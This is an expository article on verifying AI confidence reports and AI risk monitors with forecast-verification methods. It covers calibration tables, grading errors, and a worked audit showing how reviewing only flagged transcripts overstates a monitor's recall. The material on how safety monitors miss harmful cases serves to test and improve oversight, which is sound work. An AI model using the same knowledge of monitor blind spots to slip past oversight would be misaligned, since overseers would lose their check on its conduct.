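# Verifying AI confidence reports and risk monitors with the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

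## Forecasts, outcomes and the table that joins them

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened to learn how good the forecasts are and where they go wrong. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, since they issue forecasts every day and learn the result soon afterwards. The methods suit any system that attaches probabilities to events, and AI systems now do this in at least two ways. A language model may attach a *confidence report* to an answer, such as "I am 90% sure." A risk monitor, which screens the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI model, may give a transcript a score of 0.02 for the probability that it contains something harmful. Both are probability forecasts, so we can keep the same records on them that a weather office keeps on its forecasters.

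A model's confidence in an answer can be verified in the same way as a forecast of rain, even though the answer is already right or wrong when the model reports its confidence. It is enough that the forecaster commits to a probability without access to the outcome, and that somebody can establish the outcome independently. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) wrote mostly about rain, but they noted that their forecaster could also be a doctor who states the probability that a patient has a disorder. In that case too, the outcome is settled before the forecast is made.

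A forecast can also be a simple yes or no. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) treats "rain" or "no rain" as a completely confident probability forecast, with 1 and 0 as the only possible values. The same framework therefore covers monitors that only flag or pass each transcript and monitors that give a graded score.

Most of what follows uses three quantities. The *forecast*, f, is the probability that the system reports for an event, such as "this answer is correct" or "this transcript is harmful". The *outcome*, x, is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The *base rate*, p(x=1), is the share of cases in which the event occurs. For confidence reports, the event is a correct answer, so the base rate is the model's accuracy. For a monitor, it is the share of transcripts that are harmful, which may be tiny.

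### A running example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and reports one of three confidence values with each answer. It reports 0.3 on 200 answers, of which 100 are correct; 0.7 on 300 answers, of which 210 are correct; and 0.9 on 500 answers, of which 390 are correct. The table below gives the counts, with each count's share of the 1,000 answers in brackets.

| Forecast f | Correct (x = 1) | Wrong (x = 0) | All answers |
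|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 (.100) | 100 (.100) | 200 (.200) |
| 0.7 | 210 (.210) | 90 (.090) | 300 (.300) |
| 0.9 | 390 (.390) | 110 (.110) | 500 (.500) |
| All forecasts | 700 (.700) | 300 (.300) | 1,000 (1.000) |

The six shares in the body of the table are the *joint distribution* of forecast and outcome, written p(f,x). The totals at the right and along the bottom are the *marginal distributions* p(f), which is how often the model uses each value, and p(x), which is how often answers are right and wrong. Because the six shares must sum to one, any five of them determine the whole table. Brown does the same count for a forecaster who can use 13 different probabilities, where the table has 26 cells and so requires 25 numbers.

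The joint distribution leaves out the order of the cases. If a monitor worked well in March and badly in April, a table that pools the two months would not show the change. Apart from changes over time, p(f,x) contains everything in the record that is relevant to how well the forecasts match the outcomes.

### Three scores that compress the table

Evaluations usually report one or two numbers computed from this table. Three are common enough to need definitions.

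The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − x)²

N is the number of cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. In the running example, each of the 390 correct answers at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 110 wrong ones contributes 0.81. The average over all 1,000 answers is 0.214.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures only how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of cases. With one bin for each of the three forecast values, ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10.

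*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen event case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event case, with ties counting as half. When a correct and a wrong answer are drawn at random from the table, the correct one has the higher confidence in 45.3% of draws and the two tie in 34.2%. AUROC is therefore 0.453 + 0.342/2 = 0.624. AUROC depends only on the ordering of the forecasts, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged but would change the Brier score and ECE.

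### Keeping the whole table

Glenn Brier, after whom the Brier score is named, warned in 1948 that "the search for and insistence upon a single index" can lead to confusion, as quoted in Brooks and Doswell's *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (1996). DeGroot and Fienberg describe a simple case that supports his warning. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

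Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed starting verification from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. They split it into component distributions in two ways and showed that the verification methods then in use already relied on elements and summaries of these distributions. DeGroot and Fienberg had already characterised rain forecasters by how often they gave each probability and how often rain followed it, and had shown that the distributions of forecasts on rainy days and on dry days would serve as well. Murphy and Winkler made this approach the basis for verifying forecasts of any kind and gave the component distributions the names still used today. They returned to probability forecasts in *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992).

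The older practice is to compute one or a few scores and compare systems on them. Meteorologists came to call this *measures-oriented* verification. *Distributions-oriented* verification, also called diagnostic verification, examines the joint distribution and its parts, and uses scores to summarize particular features.

Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, gives a good example of what the second approach can recover. The outlooks, from the US National Weather Service, state the probability that a coming month or season will fall in the coolest, middle or warmest third of the 1961–90 record, and likewise for precipitation. They did very poorly on a standard skill score at every lead time. Wilks used the joint distribution to find the reason. The years 1995–98 were warmer and wetter than the reference period, and the forecasters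 had not allowed for this, so their probabilities were too cool and too dry overall. Yet for temperature, higher forecast probabilities went with higher frequencies of the event at all lead times. The forecasters could tell more likely cases from less likely ones, but the score combined this ability and the overall bias in one number. Wilks notes that collections of forecasts "with quite different error characteristics" could receive exactly the same score.

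Distributions-oriented verification needs a lot of data. Brooks and Doswell sorted temperature forecasts and observations into 11 categories each, which gives a table of 121 cells, with 120 free parameters to estimate from 590 days. Confidence reports and monitor scores are easier because the outcome has only two values, so the table has only two columns. Even so, a cell for a rarely used forecast or a rare outcome may hold very few cases.

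### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Any joint distribution of two quantities equals a conditional distribution times a marginal one, and there are two ways to write the product. Sorting the cases by forecast gives the *calibration-refinement factorization*:

p(f,x) = p(x|f) p(f)

The vertical bar means "given". Thus p(x|f) is the distribution of outcomes among cases that received forecast f. Murphy and Winkler called this part the calibration, and they called p(f), the frequency with which the forecaster uses each value, the *refinement*. For the running example the pieces are these:

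| Forecast f | How often the model uses it | Share correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | .200 | .500 | .500 |
| 0.7 | .300 | .700 | .300 |
| 0.9 | .500 | .780 | .220 |

Sorting the cases by outcome gives the *likelihood-base-rate factorization*:

p(f,x) = p(f|x) p(x)

Here p(f|x), the likelihood, is the distribution of forecasts among cases that turned out a given way, and p(x) supplies the base rate. The same 1,000 answers now look like this:

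| Outcome | Share of all answers | Forecast was 0.3 | Forecast was 0.7 | Forecast was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | .700 | .143 | .300 | .557 |
| Wrong | .300 | .333 | .300 | .367 |

Multiplying the factors in either table recovers the original cells. For example, the share of answers that are both correct and stated at 0.9 confidence is .500 × .780 = .390 from the first table and .700 × .557 = .390 from the second.

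The two conditional distributions are useful for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer marked "0.9" needs p(x|f), which shows how often answers with that mark are right. Someone reviewing the model's mistakes needs p(f|x), which shows how much confidence the model reported when it was wrong. For a monitor, p(x|f) gives the probability that a transcript with a score of 0.8 is harmful, while p(f|x) gives the distribution of scores among harmful transcripts and among harmless ones. Brooks and Doswell observe that p(f|x) has received less attention in forecast verification, perhaps because people tend to think of verification as seeing what happens after a forecast.

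The difference is easy to see with yes-or-no forecasts. The reference website *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, gives an invented year of daily forecasts in which the forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and rain fell on 105, with 82 days in both groups. The same 82 days make up 68% of the days with a rain forecast, which machine-learning researchers call precision, and 78% of the days when it rained, which they call recall.

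### The identity that links them

Since both products equal p(f,x), they equal each other, and dividing by p(f) gives Bayes' rule:

p(x=1|f) = p(f|x=1) p(x=1) / p(f)

The denominator also comes from the outcome side, because every forecast belongs either to an event or to a non-event:

p(f) = p(f|x=1) p(x=1) + p(f|x=0) p(x=0)

For answers marked 0.9 in the running example, the denominator is .557 × .700 + .367 × .300 = .500, and the share correct is .557 × .700 / .500 = .780, as in the first table.

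Writing the same identity in odds removes the denominator:

p(x=1|f) / p(x=0|f) = [p(f|x=1) / p(f|x=0)] × [p(x=1) / p(x=0)]

The odds that an answer marked 0.9 is correct are 390 to 110, or about 3.55. They are the product of a likelihood ratio and the base-rate odds. The likelihood ratio, .557/.367 = 1.52, is the share of correct answers marked 0.9 divided by the share of wrong answers marked 0.9. The base-rate odds, .700/.300 = 2.33, are the odds that an answer is correct before its marked confidence is considered.

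The two factorizations therefore contain the same information, as long as both parts of each are kept. Without the base rate, the two rows of p(f|x) are not enough to work out how often an answer marked 0.9 is correct. Reading .557 as that frequency would be a mistake, though an easy one to make when a report says that "56% of correct answers had confidence 0.9".

### The same forecasts read both ways: Oklahoma City

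Brooks and Doswell showed how much the two readings can differ on real data. They took 590 forecasts from 1993 and 1994 of the daily high temperature at Oklahoma City, made 12 to 24 hours ahead. They compared the human forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Norman, Oklahoma, with two sets of statistical guidance derived from computer models, the average of the two, and the rule that today will be like yesterday.

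The human forecasters were slightly more accurate on the usual measure, with a mean absolute error of 2.80°F against 3.04°F for the averaged guidance, a difference few users would notice. To compare them in more detail, Brooks and Doswell converted forecasts and observations into changes from the previous day's high, sorted the changes into bins 5°F wide, and laid out the joint table for each system. The two factorizations work the same way for temperatures as for probabilities.

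The question was whether forecasters *underforecast* large changes, that is, predict a smaller warming or cooling than occurs. Counting cells in the table for the human forecasters, and taking a large change to mean 13°F or more in either direction, gives the following:

| Days selected | Number of days | Forecast change too small | Same bin | Forecast change too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large change occurred | 86 | 41 | 40 | 5 |
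| The forecast was for a large change | 66 | 13 | 40 | 13 |

Sorted by outcome, the forecasters underforecast eight times as often as they overforecast. Sorted by forecast, the two errors are equally common. Brooks and Doswell call this a paradox, but the counts explain it. On 28 days the temperature changed by 13°F or more and the forecast was for a smaller change. All 28 count as underforecasts in the first row, and none appears in the second, because on those days nobody had forecast a large change. In the other direction, 8 overforecasts appear only in the second row. The remaining 58 days are common to both. (The outermost bins are open-ended, so "same bin" can hide some error on the most extreme days.)

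The first row does not necessarily show a fault. Brooks and Doswell write that, since errors will occur, overforecasts and underforecasts should ideally be equally likely, but even the best possible forecaster may fail that test when the cases are sorted by outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a quantity with a predictable part, which supplied one third of its variance, and an unpredictable part, which supplied the rest. The ideal forecast equals the predictable part. When the quantity reaches 2, the ideal forecast averages only about 0.67, because such high values usually come in large part from the unpredictable part.

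Lerch and colleagues then added a deliberately bad forecaster, who always adds 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the ideal forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the bad one 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Evaluating forecasts only on cases that ended in disaster can therefore make a forecaster who always predicts disaster look better than a more accurate one.

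So the 41-to-5 count does not by itself show that the Norman forecasters did poorly. The even split in the second row is some evidence in their favour, since it suggests that users could take their forecasts of large changes more or less at face value. The first row does show that large changes often came without a forecast of one, which matters to anybody who has to prepare for them, whether or not a better forecast was possible.

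Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should avoid sorting by outcome altogether, which seems too strong for a table with two outcomes. The two likelihoods and the base rate together contain the whole joint distribution, so sorting by outcome loses no information if evaluators consider all three. Judging a monitor from only one column can mislead. A monitor that gave every transcript a score of 0.99 would look excellent on the harmful transcripts, but the column for harmless ones would show that it scored those just as high.

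The Oklahoma City table also showed an advantage of the human forecasters that the mean error had hidden. On the 42 days with changes of 18°F or more, they were more than 12°F too low only once, compared with five or six times for the guidance products. Brooks and Doswell estimated that the humans added significant value on about five days out of 590, which have almost no weight in an average over all the days.

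### Terms, and a warning about "refinement"

Writers on verification may use different names for the same feature of the table. Each term below has one meaning throughout.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | How often the system uses each forecast value, p(f) | Sharpness |
| Reliability error | Mean squared gap between each forecast value and the event frequency at that value | Calibration score |
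| Resolution | How far the event frequencies at the different forecast values spread around the base rate | |
| Discrimination | How far the forecasts given when the event occurs differ from those given when it does not | |
| Base-rate bias | Gap between the mean forecast and the base rate | Unconditional bias, mean error |
| Regression bias | Forecasts too spread out or too bunched for the information they carry | Conditional bias |

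Brooks and Doswell use "conditional bias" as another name for reliability in general, but here it means only the narrower fault in the last row.

"Refinement" is more confusing because it has three meanings. Brown and Wilks follow Murphy and Winkler, who use it for the distribution p(f), which can be obtained from the forecasts alone. For DeGroot and Fienberg it is a ranking of well-calibrated forecasters, in which A is at least as refined as B if adding suitable random noise to A's forecasts could produce forecasts with B's properties. In current theoretical work it is often a score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), for example, splits the Brier score into a calibration score plus a refinement score. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among cases that received the same forecast.

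The refinement score can be low when the distribution p(f) is widely spread. A forecaster who says only 0 or 1, and is always right, has the most spread-out p(f) that the base rate allows, so the forecasts are as sharp as possible in Murphy and Winkler's sense. The same forecaster's refinement score is zero, which is the best possible value because lower is better. "Low refinement" in a paper may therefore mean good or bad forecasts, depending on how the paper defines refinement.

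## Collecting the forecast and outcome pairs

The running example started with 1,000 forecasts already paired with graded answers. To collect such pairs, an evaluator has to decide how to define the event, when to record the forecast, how to ask for it, who grades the outcome and which labels to keep with each case. Any of these decisions can change the table even if the system under test stays the same. The evaluator also has to choose which cases to review, and that choice determines which parts of the joint distribution they can estimate from the data.

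### What counts as the event

Forecasters should define the event completely before they learn the outcome. Wilson (2002) points out that nobody can verify a "chance of rain" without knowing what "chance" means. A rain forecast should also state the place and period it covers, so that people can't reinterpret it afterwards to suit what happened.

Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on the grading rule. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) graded the same answers by two rules. The lenient rule accepts an answer that contains a reference answer or forms part of one, while the strict rule requires an exact match. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower on average under the strict rule. Changing the rule therefore lowered the base rate by that much, although the answers and the confidence reports were the same.

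An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so the event could be that the current step is right or that the whole task succeeds. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, a task takes 20 steps, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. A report of 0.98 is then well calibrated for the step but far too high for the task, which succeeds about 67% of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses eventual success as the event because long tasks allow many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

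For monitors, the difficulty is usually choosing the cut-off for what counts as an event. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners that read agent transcripts and look for flaws in the test, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. Human reviewers and scanners both graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as the event. Reviewers usually gave ambiguous transcripts a 1, while the scanners often gave them a higher grade, so some of the scanners' apparent false alarms depend on the cut-off.

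### When to record the forecast

An agent's estimate of its own success can change a lot during a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. At several stages, they asked a second agent built on the same model for the probability of success. The table gives the mean forecasts.

| Model | Tasks solved | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Reviewing the finished work |
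|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the mean forecast was 31 points above the success rate at the first checkpoint, 10 points below it at the third, and 34 points above it at the final review. Pooling the stages would give a bias that applies to none of them. The drop in confidence as the agents worked was also mostly uninformative, since it was about as large on tasks they went on to solve as on tasks they failed. Each stage needs its own table, and the evaluator should choose the stage that matches the decision the forecast will inform. For example, someone deciding whether to start a task needs the forecast made before it begins.

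### How to ask for it

The wording and format of the request can matter even more. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, ran an audit of five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with hypotheses and pass marks registered in advance. The models answered 500 questions from each of six sets, covering factual recall and mathematics, which gave 15,000 answers in all. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats:

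- Format A asked for a whole number from 0 to 100.
- Format B asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to fixed probabilities.
- Format C let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

Formats that measure the same thing should rank the answers in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, had to reach 0.60 to pass. It was +0.126 between A and B, −0.069 between A and C, and +0.247 between B and C.

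In format A, 13,121 of the 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. Under the scoring in format C, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that acted on a confidence of 90% would never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more.

The correlations may exaggerate the instability somewhat. When seven out of eight reports are 90 or higher, little variation is left to correlate, and format C has only two values. The formats also differ much more than two paraphrases of one question would. Other models may be more consistent than these five. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of GPT-4o mini gave consistent results across paraphrased prompts and different number scales on PopQA, one of the datasets in the Qwen audit. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026)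 found confidence more stable across prompts in larger models, and the largest model in the audit has only 7 billion parameters.

Larger models' forecasts also depend on how they are elicited. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared number scales on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was almost the same on successful work (0.11) as on failures (0.12), so the new prompt reduced overconfidence without helping to tell good work from bad.

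Confidence read from a model's internal probabilities also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and computed the probability that the model assigned to each answer's words. This probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The answers' ranking by probability also changed, and the mean AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so on average it looked better than the internal measure computed after the bare question and worse than the one computed after the original prompt.

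An evaluator should therefore treat each combination of model, prompt and format as a separate forecaster, and test the combination that people will use. The record should also show which forecasts were missing. Hathidara entered 0.5 whenever an agent failed to state its confidence in the required form. In one experiment with simulated web shopping, the untrained model used the required form only 8% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.502. Most of its recorded forecasts must have been the default 0.5, so the AUROC shows little about what the model could have predicted.

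### Who grades the outcome

Automatic graders make mistakes, and a high overall agreement rate can hide where those mistakes are concentrated. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 graded outputs from the Qwen audit, and the people agreed with the automatic grade on 195. All five errors came from the symbolic mathematics grader, which had rejected correct answers because of their formatting and had an agreement rate of only 90%.

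To see how grading errors change the table in the running example, suppose the grader rejects 10% of correct answers at every confidence level and accepts no wrong ones.

| Forecast f | Really correct | Graded correct | True share correct | Recorded share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | .500 | .450 |
| 0.7 | 210 of 300 | 189 of 300 | .700 | .630 |
| 0.9 | 390 of 500 | 351 of 500 | .780 | .702 |
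| All forecasts | 700 of 1,000 | 630 of 1,000 | .700 | .630 |

Every entry in p(x|f) is now wrong, and ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The other factorization is also wrong. The base rate is 7 points too low because 70 correct answers are counted as wrong, 39 of them with a confidence of 0.9. The share of "wrong" answers with a confidence of 0.9 therefore rises from 0.367 to 0.403, and AUROC drops from 0.624 to 0.600. The grader's errors alone make the model appear both less accurate and worse at recognizing its mistakes.

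If the grader's error rates are known, the evaluator can undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for overall accuracy, and the same algebra works at each forecast value. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and p the true frequency. Then:

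recorded frequency = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

p = (recorded frequency + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 1, so the recorded frequency of .702 is corrected to .702/.9 = .780. A grader that errs in both directions also narrows the gap between the frequencies. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, true frequencies of .50 and .90 are recorded as .60 and .84, so the forecasts seem to separate the cases less well than they do.

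The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a human-graded sample, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. For a grader with these last error rates that accepts 30% of answers, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human-graded examples, even with unlimited automatic grades. Using rates estimated for another model is risky. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying one correction to several models can reverse the apparent order of two of them.

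The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same at every confidence level. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show how much it can matter where the errors fall. They used exact-match grades to choose among several ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. On 141 new answers, the chosen adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the raw confidence when exact match graded the answers, but worsened it by 0.103 when humans graded them. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

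Feng and colleagues derive an identity that explains the reversal. Let a and b be two ways of assigning confidence to the same N answers, s the automatic grade and x the true outcome. The error in the difference between their Brier scores (a minus b) is:

−(2/N) Σ (f_a − f_b)(s − x)

For one correct answer that exact match rejected, the adjusted confidence was 0.72 and the raw confidence was 1.00. The product (−0.28)(−1) is positive, so the error lowers the adjusted forecast's Brier score relative to the raw one. Wrongly rejecting an answer always favours the method that gave it less confidence. On a second set of questions, the disadvantage under human grades shrank to 0.017, and its interval included zero. Counting the model's refusals to answer as failures raised it to 0.051, with an interval that excluded zero, so even here the result depended on how the event was defined.

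A larger sample does not correct grading errors that are linked to the forecast. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the grader and the confidence method share a bias, for example towards answers of a certain length, it skews AUROC in a consistent direction. Human graders can introduce a similar link if they see the forecast. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers had access to the scanners' output, which may have made some grades more likely to agree with the flags. In the later part of their study, Feng and colleagues sealed all the automatic scores before annotation began and showed the annotators only the question and the answer.

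### Which labels to keep

Each pair should be labeled with its task and, if there are several, its attempt and step. Without these labels, it is impossible to tell whether the forecasts identify failures within a task or only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. In the Qwen audit, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with a signal read from the models' internal states. The correlation was 0.83 after recalibration within each combination of model and question set. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

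In agent data, the position of a step can be equally misleading. Hathidara trained agents to forecast their own success in three simulated environments, and the forecasts' AUROC over all steps was 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the agent's confidence in two of the three environments. Hathidara then removed the part of the confidence that these two variables explain, which was possible only because the records included step numbers. The remaining AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the forecasts did contain information beyond step number and output length.

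### Which cases to review

Grading is often expensive, so evaluators may review only some cases. How they select those cases determines which factor of the joint distribution they can estimate.

| Cases selected for review | What they estimate directly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all cases | The whole table | Nothing, though rare events may hardly appear |
| Fixed numbers of events and non-events | p(f\|x) | The base rate, and therefore p(x\|f) |
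| Only cases that the monitor flagged | p(x\|f) for the flags | Everything about unflagged cases |
| Random samples of flagged and unflagged cases | p(x\|f) for both groups | Nothing, if the evaluator knows the size of each group |

A test set balanced by outcome gives a wrong p(x|f) unless the real base rate is one half. If an evaluator drew 300 correct and 300 wrong answers from the running example, about 167 of the correct answers and 110 of the wrong ones would have a confidence of 0.9. At that confidence, 60% of the sampled answers would be correct, compared with 78% in the full data. The likelihoods p(f|x) would still be right, so an evaluator who knew the true base rate from another source could use Bayes' rule to recover the 78%.

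Reviewing only flagged cases shows how often a flag is right, but not how many harmful cases were never flagged.

### An audit of 100,000 transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 500. Reviewers check all 500 and find that 50 are harmful. They also check a random 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged transcripts and find 2 harmful ones.

The reviewers read every flagged transcript but only about one in 100 of the others. They found 52 harmful transcripts, 50 of which the monitor had flagged. The unweighted recall, 50/52 = 96%, is too high because it undercounts the harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. Each reviewed transcript should be weighted by the number it represents, which is the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged transcript has a weight of 1, and an unflagged one has a weight of 99,500/1,000 = 99.5.

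| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 199 | 99,301 | 99,500 |
| All (estimated) | 249 | 99,751 | 100,000 |

The 2 harmful transcripts in the sample represent about 199 that the monitor missed. It caught 50, so there are about 249 harmful transcripts in total and its recall is about 20%.

This estimate rests on only two transcripts. If the reviewers had found one, estimated recall would have been 33%, and with three it would have been 14%. An exact 95% interval for 2 cases out of 1,000 runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%, which means between 24 and 717 missed transcripts. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 67%, so the audit rules out 96% but can't establish whether the monitor catches most of the harmful transcripts or very few. Finding none in the 1,000 would still have been compatible with up to about 370 missed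 transcripts.

Grading errors matter a great deal when positive findings are this rare. If reviewers wrongly called 0.2% of harmless transcripts harmful, they would produce about two false findings in 1,000, even if the monitor had missed nothing. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports for cases of harm in pregnancy, had the same problem with an automatic classifier. With about one true case in 1,000, a classifier yields more false positives than true cases unless its specificity is nearly perfect. A second reviewer should check the audit's two positive findings, which would take very little time.

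Epidemiologists call the mistake behind the 96% figure *verification bias*. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes it for software that identifies patients with a disease from their medical records. In the paper's example, reviewers check 50 of 100 positive results and 50 of 1,000 negative results. Recall appears to be 94%, but falls to 62% after correcting for the different sampling rates. The share of positive results that are right needs no correction, because the reviewers sampled positive and negative results separately.

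Mohl and colleagues used the same weighting in their study of benchmark flaws. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They estimated one scanner's recall for broken tools at 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. They had wanted about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate. If one in ten transcripts had a flaw, a random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts to include that many.

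If the monitor gives graded scores and the missed cases tend to have higher ones, reviewers can get a better estimate from the same effort by dividing the unflagged transcripts into score bands and checking a larger share of the higher bands. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines bands with extra sampling of likely errors within each band, and the bands protect the estimate when the scores are poorly calibrated. Every band needs some reviews, because harmful transcripts in an unreviewed band would be left out of the estimate.

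### How much data the table needs

Five numbers were enough to fill in the running example's table. With K forecast values, the evaluator has to estimate 2K − 1 numbers, which could mean 201 for a confidence scale from 0 to 100.

Dai and Wang found only 15 to 28 different numbers in each model's confidence reports, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of those reports. This makes the table smaller but leaves most of its rows nearly empty. In the Qwen audit, only 1,879 reports were below 90, or about 63 for each set of 500 questions. The standard error of an observed frequency of .78 is about 2 percentage points with 500 answers at a forecast value, and about 9 points with 20 answers.

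Comparing two systems on the same cases takes much more data, because a full description has to include how often each pair of forecasts occurs with each outcome. With K possible forecast values and two outcomes, this requires 2K² − 1 numbers, which is 17 for three forecast values and 337 for the 13 values in Brown's example.

Evaluators can describe the joint distribution with fewer numbers by grouping forecasts into bins or fitting a simple model. Murphy and Wilks (1998), in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification*, replaced the 21 numbers for a set of rain forecasts with four. Two describe a straight line for the frequency of rain at each forecast probability, and two describe a smooth curve for how often forecasters used each probability. The fit evens out random variation at probabilities with few forecasts, but it also hides any real departure from the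 line, so the evaluator should compare it with the raw frequencies.

### Resampling by task

The *bootstrap* is a common way to put an interval around a score. The evaluator draws a sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The simple version treats the cases as independent, which is often untrue of AI data because all the steps in an agent's attempt share one outcome, and several models may have answered the same question.

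Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, reports its confidence at 10 steps in each, and succeeds at 70 of them. This produces 1,000 pairs but only 100 separate outcomes. Resampling single steps would give the base rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 9. Resampling whole tasks, with all the pairs from each, corrects this. Hathidara did this for agents running live. For recorded attempts, Hathidara resampled single steps and notes that the intervals understate the uncertainty.

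In a weighted audit, the evaluator should resample the flagged and unflagged groups separately so that each keeps its size. Even then, the bootstrap works poorly with very few events. In the audit of 100,000 transcripts, about 13% of the resamples would contain neither of the two harmful unflagged transcripts and would give a recall of 100%. The exact interval is safer in this case if the two transcripts are independent. If both came from one user's conversations, they would be closer to a single finding, and the range for recall would be wider.

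## Reading the table by forecast: calibration and refinement

Evaluators usually plot p(x|f), the event frequency at each forecast value, as a reliability diagram with a histogram of p(f) underneath. These two parts of the calibration-refinement factorization also determine the Brier score, which splits into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating likely cases from unlikely ones, and a term for the difficulty of the task. ECE measures only miscalibration, so two systems with the same ECE can differ greatly in how useful their forecasts are.

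### The reliability diagram

The diagram has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis, with one point for each forecast value. The running example gives the points (0.3, 0.50), (0.7, 0.70) and (0.9, 0.78). The diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks perfect calibration. The point at 0.9 lies below it, so the model is overconfident there. The point at 0.3 lies above it, because half of those answers are correct. The points rise less steeply than the diagonal, which is a sign of regression bias.

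If the forecasts take many different values, the evaluator has to group them into bins. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each marker at the mean forecast in the bin rather than at the bin's centre. Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 1.0, every forecast in it is 0.98, and 90% of the answers are correct. A marker at the centre would sit on the diagonal and hide an overconfidence of 8 percentage points.

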